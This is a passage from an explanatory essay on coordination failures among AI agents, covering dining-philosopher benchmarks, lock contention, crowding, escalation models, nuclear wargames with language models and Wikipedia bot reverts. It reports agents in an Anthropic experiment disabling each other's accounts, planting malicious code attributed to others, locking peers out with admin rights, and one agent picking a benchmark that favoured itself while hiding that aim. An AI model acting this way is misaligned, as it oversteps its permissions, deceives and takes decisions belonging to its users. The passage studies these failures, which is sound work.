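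In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each philosopher picks a side at random, takes that fork when it is free, and puts it back if the other fork is not available. Sooner or later two neighbors choose differently, so the probability of a permanent deadlock is zero. One philosopher can still go hungry while the others eat. Chandy and Misra point out that settling a conflict requires some property that distinguishes one participant, and that settling conflicts fairly requires that the same participant not always have that property.

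### Language models at the table

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so Lehmann and Rabin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But copies of one model with the same instructions and the same view of the table may behave similarly enough to get stuck. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this by giving each of five philosophers its own instance of the same model. At every step, the software shows each instance the state of its two forks, and the model chooses to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats and then returns them. An episode lasts up to 30 steps.

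The table shows the share of episodes that ended in deadlock when the philosophers could not communicate, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The random player picks a legal action at random.

| Model | Episodes per condition | All act at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
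| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random player | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

When all five philosophers acted at once, every model had a higher deadlock rate than the random player, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the random player's. This fits the theory, since five random players rarely all do the same thing. Taking turns removes much of the symmetry, because each philosopher sees what the previous one just did.

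Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, under different conditions. The philosophers all acted at once in every test.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default instructions, no discussion | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of discussion before each action | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of discussion | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
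| Five rounds of discussion | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbors' actions | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

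One round of discussion prevented at most one deadlock in 30 episodes. All five philosophers announce their plans and learn of the clash at the same time, then have to act, so they may all change course in the same way. Further rounds let them settle on different roles but require four to five times as many model calls.

The rule about forks added no overhead and produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition, but it distributed them less evenly than any other condition in the study. The study calls the rule resource ordering, though it has even-numbered philosophers start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left instead of numbering the forks, as Dijkstra did. This prevents a circular wait at a round table, but Dijkstra's numbering would also work for agents that share files or accounts in a less regular pattern.

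The result for ten philosophers probably depends on the round table too. A full circle there requires all ten agents to hold one fork each, which is less likely than five agents doing so. In a company, two agents can form a circle by themselves, as support and billing do, and adding agents creates more pairs that could do the same.

These samples are small. When no episode out of n ends in deadlock, the upper end of the confidence interval is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. For 20 episodes this gives 16.1%, so an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in six. The study also counts an episode as a deadlock if the philosophers run out of time before eating enough meals. That explains the odd result for Claude Opus 4.5, which did no better when taking turns. Its philosophers spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many episodes ran out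 of time. The study counts a circular wait as a deadlock as soon as it forms, although the philosophers could still escape by releasing a fork.

All five models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Their evidence shows that the protocol can make a very large difference for one model. But the choice of model matters too, because the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are far apart under identical conditions.

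### No deadlock and no dinner

One further condition in DPBench removed the goal from Gemini's instructions and left only the rules. All 20 episodes deadlocked and nobody ate, yet the group received a perfect score for fairness, because everyone had eaten equally little. The same researchers examined this kind of mismatch in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), which covers 630 episodes with seven models or model versions. Here the philosophers take turns in a shuffled order, and the software gives each episode a reward:

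r = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × (throughput) − 0.3 × (inequality) − 0.1 × (idleness)

The first term is 1 if the episode avoids deadlock and 0 otherwise. Throughput is the number of meals per philosopher per round, inequality is the variance in meals between philosophers, and idleness is the share of actions in which a philosopher deliberately does nothing.

With five philosophers, Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 even though its philosophers ate no meals. It earned 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 83.3% of episodes and lost 0.006 for idleness. It incurred no inequality penalty because no philosopher ate. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.454, although its philosophers ate about 1.4 meals per episode. Another model received a reward of 1.0 for output that the software could not interpret as actions.

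The study also used this reward to train Qwen3-14B, a smaller open-weight model, but training did not help. The average reward went from 0.128 to 0.092, a difference well within chance, and throughput fell from 0.020 to 0.008. A single short training run does not show that training agents to share resources is futile, or that the flawed reward caused the poor result. The Mistral figures do show that a team can avoid deadlock and still accomplish nothing.

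### Locks held by slow agents

Software usually protects shared data with locks. A lock gives one program exclusive use of a resource until the program releases it. Dijkstra considered locking resources in numbered order acceptable only where delays are rare and very short. Ordinary databases can meet that standard because they hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while its model runs.

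Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on ten tasks in which agents had to use the same data. Under a standard scheme, where an agent locks whatever it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after another. Agents tend to search widely before acting, so they lock a lot of data, and they often can't request every lock in advance because their plans change as they work. Forcing one agent to give up its locks doesn't cleanly resolve a deadlock, because its changes to a live system have already taken effect.

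Developers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, had similar trouble when they let agents claim tasks through a shared file. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor reported in a follow-up post that more prompting did not help. In DPBench, one paragraph of instructions was enough, though the setting was much simpler.

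Removing the locks avoids the waiting but lets agents interfere with each other's work. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that reads a file and writes code calling a function in it, while a second agent renames that function. Each agent does its own job correctly, but the combined program breaks. The paper cites a coding system that succeeded on 63.3% of tasks when each agent had its own copy of the files, but on 55.5% when the agents shared files. A single agent succeeded on 57.2%, slightly more than the team with shared files.

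Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live computing cluster in which one agent had to replace a faulty software version everywhere it was running, while another had to make a trial copy of one of the affected services. The first agent listed the services to fix before the copy existed, and the second copied the service before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the copy still contained the faulty version. The copy would have had the correct version if either agent had finished before the other began. Without coordination, the agents in the study produced a correct result in only 13% of trials.

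### Crowding by similar agents

Agents crowd each other more when they make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes these matching choices to how little distinguishes one agent from another beyond its context, the software around it and the underlying model. When these are the same, agents often choose alike even if they have countless options.

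In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each needed a name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". The name suits a first playable version, and any one agent could have used it without trouble. But two agents picked at random would have had the same name at least 35% of the time. Agents can overlap even when they can communicate. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

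The job-queue experiment shows how similar choices can use up a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose the system fills its slots by picking requests at random, so that an agent's share of the slots matches its share of the requests. Ten agents that each ask once per second get 10% apiece. If one agent raises its rate to 30 requests per second, its share jumps to 30/39, or about 77%, so each agent has an incentive to ask more often. If all ten raise their rate to 30, each is back to 10%, but the system now has to handle 300 requests per second instead of 10. Every request is valid and comes from an agent with a real job to submit. The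 damage comes from the total number of requests and can't be seen in any single one. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system would have accepted under a lighter load, so the figures are better evidence of the flood of requests than of lost jobs.

Crowding can also cancel the benefit of a larger team. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The agents worked well in parallel while they had many separate bugs to fix. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, so that different agents hit different bugs.

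In Anthropic's largest test of shared work, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the common version. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were completed because they often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

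Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents worked separately. Anthropic measured how much of the content in each agent's files came from other agents, and the share was typically very low for these two models. Only Sonnet 5 merged often while also doing substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

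A low sharing score is not necessarily a failure, because keeping to separate files may be a sensible way to divide the work. Every group produced a poor game, so a high merge rate does not mean the work was good. The comparison does show that newer models can avoid piling up conflicting changes, at least when they all have the same assignment. In a separate Anthropic experiment, agents with incompatible assignments sabotaged one another.

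## Escalation between agents

Agents with incompatible goals can push each other to take stronger and stronger actions, as the inventory and cash-flow agents do in Reid and colleagues' retail example. Whether the exchange escalates or dies down depends on how strongly each agent responds to the other.

### The product of two responses

Suppose that a number can express how forceful a move is. Agent A answers each of B's moves with one that is a times as forceful, and B answers each of A's moves with one that is b times as forceful. If A opens with a move of force x₀, B replies with force b·x₀, and A's next move has force ab·x₀. Every full round multiplies the force by ab, so after n rounds A's move has force

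xₙ = (ab)ⁿ · x₀

The exchange escalates if ab is greater than 1 and fades if ab is less than 1.

A conflict can escalate even if only one agent is aggressive. Suppose A always answers with 10% less force than it received, so a = 0.9, while B answers with 20% more, so b = 1.2. Each round then multiplies the force by the product of a and b, 1.08, and the force doubles about every nine rounds. A could truthfully report that it had never matched a move from B. If A answered with 20% less force, the product would be 0.96 and the conflict would fade. One agent's restraint can stop an escalation, but only if it brings the product to 1 or less.

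Two copies of the same model with similar instructions will probably respond in similar ways, so a and b should be roughly equal. If both copies tend to answer even slightly more strongly than the message they received, neither offsets the other and the exchange escalates. Anthropic saw an extreme case of matching behavior in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

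Fixed factors describe simple programs better than they describe language models, which can answer mildly on one turn and harshly on the next. When the factors vary, the current force is the starting force multiplied by every factor so far. If one agent declines to retaliate, its factor is zero and the exchange ends, no matter how far it has gone.

### Richardson's arms race

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) described arms races with a pair of equations in which spending changes continuously. Middlebury's *Analysis of The Richardson Arms Race Model* (2022), a set of lecture notes, uses x for the arms spending of a Blue nation and y for that of a Red nation:

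x′ = ay − mx + r

y′ = bx − ny + s

The rates at which spending changes are x′ and y′. The term ay means that Blue arms faster when Red spends more. The term −mx represents the burden of Blue's own spending, which slows its arming. The constant r represents grievances or ambitions that would lead Blue to arm even if neither side had weapons. The second equation has the corresponding terms for Red.

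Spending stops changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x* = (nr + as) / (mn − ab)

y* = (ms + br) / (mn − ab)

To find out whether spending returns to this point after a disturbance, one looks for disturbances that grow or shrink in proportion to e^λt. The possible values of λ solve

λ² + (m + n)λ + (mn − ab) = 0

If mn > ab, both solutions are negative, so every disturbance dies away and the race is stable. If ab > mn, one solution is positive, and spending grows without limit if both sides have positive grievances. When m and n both equal 1, the threshold is ab = 1, as in the simpler model.

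The table shows what happens if m and n are 1, both grievances are 10, and the two sides react equally strongly.

| Strength of reaction (a = b) | Level at which each side's spending settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | None, because spending keeps growing |

A stable race can therefore still settle at a high level. Halving the grievances would halve the first three levels, but only weaker reactions or stronger restraints can stop the growth in the last row.

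The restraints may be especially weak for AI agents, because an agent can undo another agent's work with a single tool call, while a nation has to pay for its weapons. Richardson's restraint coefficients, m and n, would then be small, and even mild reactions could outweigh them.

Richardson's arms race model is hard to apply precisely because, as Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Richardson did not specify what the equations refer to. This makes them useful in many settings, but nobody can test them without adding an interpretation. Sabotage between agents, for example, has no obvious unit of measurement. A dispute between two booksellers' programs is such a clear example of escalation partly because it can be measured in prices.

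### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million the next day, and that the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57 by that evening.

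Eisen kept watching and found the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of these factors is about 1.2684, so both prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Starting from $3,536,675.57, eight more rounds bring the price to within $100 of the highest price, $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on April 18.

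Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not have the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere, so its price had to cover that cost and leave a profit. Profnath always undercut bordeebook, but prices still rose because profnath's factor was so close to 1 that it offset almost none of bordeebook's markup.

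No single price change stood out. Each one followed its seller's rule exactly, and an alarm set to catch daily increases above 30% would never have gone off as the price rose to $23 million. Any person could have seen from the used copies at $35.54 that something was wrong, but the two programs evidently didn't factor them in. Eisen notes that neither program had a built-in check on whether its price was sensible.

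On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. The reset left the product of the two factors unchanged, so the same rules would have pushed the price from $134.97 past the old peak in 51 days. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on April 23. Three days later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that profnath had dropped out of the contest. By then, bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, although a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

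### One backend and three languages

Language-model agents can respond in many ways, including ones nobody anticipated, whereas the booksellers' programs could only change a number. Anthropic tested how agents use this freedom in an experiment published in August 2026, prompted by behavior it had seen in real use.

In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A fourth machine hosted a Python backend, the server-side part of an application. Each agent was told to convert this backend to a different language, and at first none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

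The orders were ordinary, but at most one agent could succeed. In every model that Anthropic tested, the agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own versions and sabotage the others, which gave the other agents reason to suspect the same. Their methods became increasingly aggressive and included disabling each other's accounts, leaving programs running that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planting malicious code that appeared to come from another agent.

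The agents' reasoning shows how an ordinary task could lead to such measures. One agent running on Mythos Preview noted that it could use its administrative rights to revoke the other two agents' access. It called this very aggressive and possibly harmful to real colleagues, but weighed that against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. An agent that expects such a fight can see a lockout as the responsible way to restore order.

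Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out, for example by revoking their access |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to take further part |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The agents reach none of these endings within the four hours |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in force or did not settle, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

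In many of the truces, an agent realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. The agents then apologized in written notes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and admitted: "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

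With 120 runs, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 98% figure. If it represents 118 truces, the 95% confidence interval is about 94% to 99.5%. However, the figure reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 first won by force, then later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. A company whose agents fought this way would still have to deal with any damage they did before the truce.

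More capable agents did not reliably use less force. Anthropic observed that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict constructively. A more capable agent is better at working out why another agent keeps undoing its changes, but it is also better and faster at taking control of a server. Anthropic attributes the worst behavior to a failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly made this mistake, so they kept escalating to follow their own orders.

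A truce may also fail to give the users what they want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest that the best-performing language would win. The agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a metric for its own benefit. When Rust won, the other two agents gracefully gave up the tasks their users had set. The contest ended the fight without force, but the agents had made a decision that was their users' to make.

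The experiment does not show how much of the behavior comes from the models and how much from the setup. The agents had enough control over the shared server to lock each other out. With narrower permissions, the same suspicions might have led to nothing worse than complaints. The agents' orders also contradicted each other, and nothing in the setup determined which should prevail. Lyu and colleagues ended their livelock by ranking the agents in advance, and a similar ranking might have prevented much of this conflict. Anthropic describes only this arrangement, so its results cannot separate the effects of shared control and contradictory orders. All the agents in a run also used the same Claude model, so the experiment does not show how an agent from another company would respond to a lockout or an apology.

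### Thirty options in a nuclear crisis

Simulated international crises make escalation easier to measure, because the designer can rank the possible moves in advance. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarizes a wargame of this kind in which all five language models showed some form of escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examines the exchange between two opponents more closely, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

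Each pair of models met six times across different scenarios, and each model also played itself once, for 21 matches and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

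The models chose from 30 actions. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne had given each action a value. The eight conciliatory options ran from −95 for complete surrender to −5 for a minimal concession. A return to the positions held before the crisis counted as 0, all-out conventional war as 100, a limited nuclear strike as 450, a threat against major cities as 850, and full-scale nuclear war as 1000.

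The next table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level, counting both sides when it played itself. The last two columns show its wins against the other models.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1000 | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
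| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side chose an option at 450 or above in 95% of the matches, which Payne describes as the use of tactical nuclear weapons. That label is slightly too strong, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats, and a model could choose them without having fired anything.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. The median value of its highest action in a match was 175 in the open-ended scenarios and 900 in those with a deadline. For example, in one match against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons on turn 17 and carried it out. On turn 18, it threatened more but returned to conventional operations. On turn 19, it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and predicted a conventional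 attack.

A deadline may encourage escalation because, as it nears, each side has less need to consider how the other will answer. In Payne's deadline matches, whoever held more territory at the final turn won, and nobody could answer a move made on that turn. A losing side near the deadline therefore had less to fear from escalating and more to lose by holding back. But the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy their regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

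No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options in any of the 21 matches. The mildest action they took was returning to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats did not often make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe. After actions at 450 or higher, the figure was 18%.

Recognizing the danger did not reliably prevent escalation. In one match, Claude identified a spiral in which each side mistook the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would invite challenges from every rival.

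### One decision and many turns

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found models much less willing to use nuclear weapons. The benchmark, published in August, has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a state facing a crisis and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses across all the topics.

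The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation responses. They chose nuclear use in less than 2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. GPT-5.2 is the only model version that appears in both studies.

These rates do not contradict Payne's results as sharply as they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues count single decisions while Payne counts whole matches. An average match lasted almost 16 turns and contained about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a match would be

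1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

If the chance per decision were 10%, which is within the benchmark's range for threats and use combined, the result would be 96%. A high rate per match can therefore arise even if neither side reacts to the other. This calculation does not reproduce Payne's game, because successive turns are not independent, but it shows that the 95% figure is weak evidence of a feedback loop. Opponents' responses to nuclear-level actions are more informative, because they show what one side did after the other had moved.

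In the benchmark, models also often answered the same escalation prompt inconsistently. All five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A harsh answer has no consequences in the benchmark because the scenario ends at once. In a long exchange, the opponent must respond to it, so chance variation on one turn can alter everything that follows. This makes individual matches in Payne's study hard to interpret, since each pair of the three models met only six times and under varying conditions.

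Jensen and colleagues tested whether framing encourages escalation by adding sentences that said the crisis threatened the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. Which state the models advised mattered more, with an average share of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real nuclear doctrines, so it is not necessarily a bias.

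### Rules that reward the stronger move

The rules of Payne's game gave the models reasons to escalate. After each turn, the side with the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the match. A side that conceded therefore usually lost territory immediately. Both sides moved at once, so a model couldn't make its concession conditional on the other side conceding in the same turn. The scenarios added to the pressure, and one included a warning that allies would start to defect if a leader backed down or appeared weak.

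The rules made escalation attractive, which may explain much of what the three models had in common, including their refusal to make concessions. But the rules did not force every pair of players to escalate, and they explain less of how the models differed. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the match lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, in a different open-ended scenario, the match turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

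The game also included accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The opponent saw the stronger action without learning that it was unintended. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, counts 46 such accidents in 21 matches. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars resulted from accidents, in which the software raised GPT-5.2's chosen actions from 950 and 725 to 1000. The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the last nuclear column therefore includes no deliberate choices of full-scale war, although both original choices were already extreme.

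League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation may depend more on the goals players are given than on the models. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players who could describe any move they liked. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

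League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times. The game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they say they do not know which one mattered. It initially set no goals, and it never offered a menu of moves. Other researchers blame the models' training data, which contains much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about how to de-escalate. To separate these explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves independently.

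When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the benchmark's prompts with "none of the above" as an additional option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, most of which combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one included a nuclear element. This suggests that a fixed list of options can hide conditional offers, though the reviewers could match most of the alternatives to an option already on the list.

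Anthropic's experiment suggests that agents can escalate without being given a menu of actions. Its agents could do anything the server allowed, and they still moved from suspicion to sabotage. They did have explicit and incompatible goals, like Red in the third version of League and Dawson's game. If such goals are the main cause, escalation is a practical concern well beyond wargames, because companies normally give their agents explicit goals.

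## Circular disputes and premature agreement

A dispute can also go on indefinitely without escalating. In a circular dispute, agents return to positions they have already taken and rejected, and each return can look like a sensible answer to the latest objection.

### Rules that undo each other

ESLint is a program that finds and fixes faults in JavaScript code, following rules that its users choose. An ESLint release note (2025) describes a configuration in which one rule forbids a semicolon at the end of a statement and another requires one. ESLint makes its fixes in several passes, so when rules conflict, one pass can reverse the last. In the example from ESLint's *Circular fixes detected …*, one rule removes a trailing comma and another puts it back. Older versions did not report such conflicts directly, and users saw only that the fixed code still contained fixable errors. ESLint now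 warns of the cycle, and the usual remedy is to remove or change one of the rules.

Agents that review each other's work can get stuck in a circular dispute. For example, a legal reviewer might require a refund notice to include a 60-word list of conditions, while a style reviewer limits the whole notice to 50 words. The writer agent adds the conditions, which makes the notice too long, then cuts it to 50 words, which drops a condition. Both reviewers apply their rules correctly, and each revision fixes the problem it was meant to fix, but the notice is never finished because each fix brings back the other reviewer's objection.

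A limit of 80 words would make an acceptable notice possible, but the dispute might continue. If the writer always shortens the notice by deleting conditions and restores them by going back to its long first draft, it will keep alternating between the same two versions. A circular dispute can therefore happen even when the rules are compatible, if the writer deals with one reviewer at a time.

### A majority for every change

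Three agents can go around in a circle even if each has a consistent view and they settle every question by majority vote. Suppose that a support agent, a billing agent and a compliance agent have to choose between a full refund (X), a credit on the customer's account (Y) and referral to a person (Z). They rank the options as follows:

- Support: X > Y > Z
- Billing: Y > Z > X
- Compliance: Z > X > Y

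The group starts with X, and any agent may propose a replacement.

| Current choice | Proposal | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (full refund) | Z (referral) | Billing, compliance | Support |
| Z (referral) | Y (credit) | Support, billing | Compliance |
| Y (credit) | X (full refund) | Support, compliance | Billing |

After three votes, the group is back at X, and the same two agents again have good reason to propose Z. No agent has changed its ranking or voted against it. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

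Each agent can rank three options in six ways, which gives 6³ = 216 combinations for three agents. Twelve of these produce a cycle, so if all combinations were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6% of the time. A cycle needs three different rankings, so it is less likely among copies of one model with the same instructions than among agents with different jobs.

### What makes a dispute end

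If the number of open objections falls at every step, a dispute that starts with n objections must end within n steps, because the number cannot drop below zero. *LCM* prevents endless delegation in the same way, by requiring every delegation to hand over a smaller task.

The dispute over the refund notice fails this test because each repair resolves one objection but raises another. Software that enforced the test would reject the first such repair and stop with one objection still open. That would end the dispute, but a person would still have to decide which reviewer's rule matters more.

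The rule can also block improvements. A rewrite that corrects a serious error but introduces two typos raises the count, so the software would refuse it. Developers could avoid this by freezing the list of objections after the first review, but then nobody could object to faults introduced by later repairs. Another weakness is that the count falls whenever a reviewer withdraws an objection, even a correct one.

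A dispute also has to end if the agents cannot reopen settled points. If each vote permanently eliminates the losing option, a dispute over k options takes at most k − 1 votes. The three options above would take two votes, but the result would depend on the order of the votes.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
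| Z against X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. A ban on reopening also prevents the agents from using late evidence. Developers can make an exception for new evidence, but then the dispute is certain to end only if new evidence runs out. The software also has to recognize a rejected option when an agent rewords it, such as a credit brought back as a "goodwill balance".

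A stalled debate is easier to detect when agents give definite answers, such as a letter on a multiple-choice test. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a debate system that stops two agents if they repeatedly swap answers, or if they still disagree and neither changes its answer. Either pattern is a reasonable sign that more rounds won't help, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

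The best-known case of automated editors undoing each other's work involves Wikipedia's bots, which are programs that make routine edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. Bots were also more likely than people to revert each other in turn, and some exchanges continued for years. The paper described these exchanges as sterile fights between well-meaning programs.

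The gap between 105 and 3 partly reflects how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The larger problem is that a revert may not mean disagreement.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They sorted these by the comments that bots leave with their edits and checked samples by hand. Maintaining redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. In about 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. They estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%. Their data cover fewer languages and six more years than the original study, so the share of real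 conflicts in the earlier period may have been different.

One supposed fight involved Xqbot and DarknessBot. Somebody changed the spacing around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a page that redirects readers to it. Later that year, somebody else changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. That update counted as a revert because it restored the redirect's earlier text. Both bots used the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement was between the people who had renamed the article.

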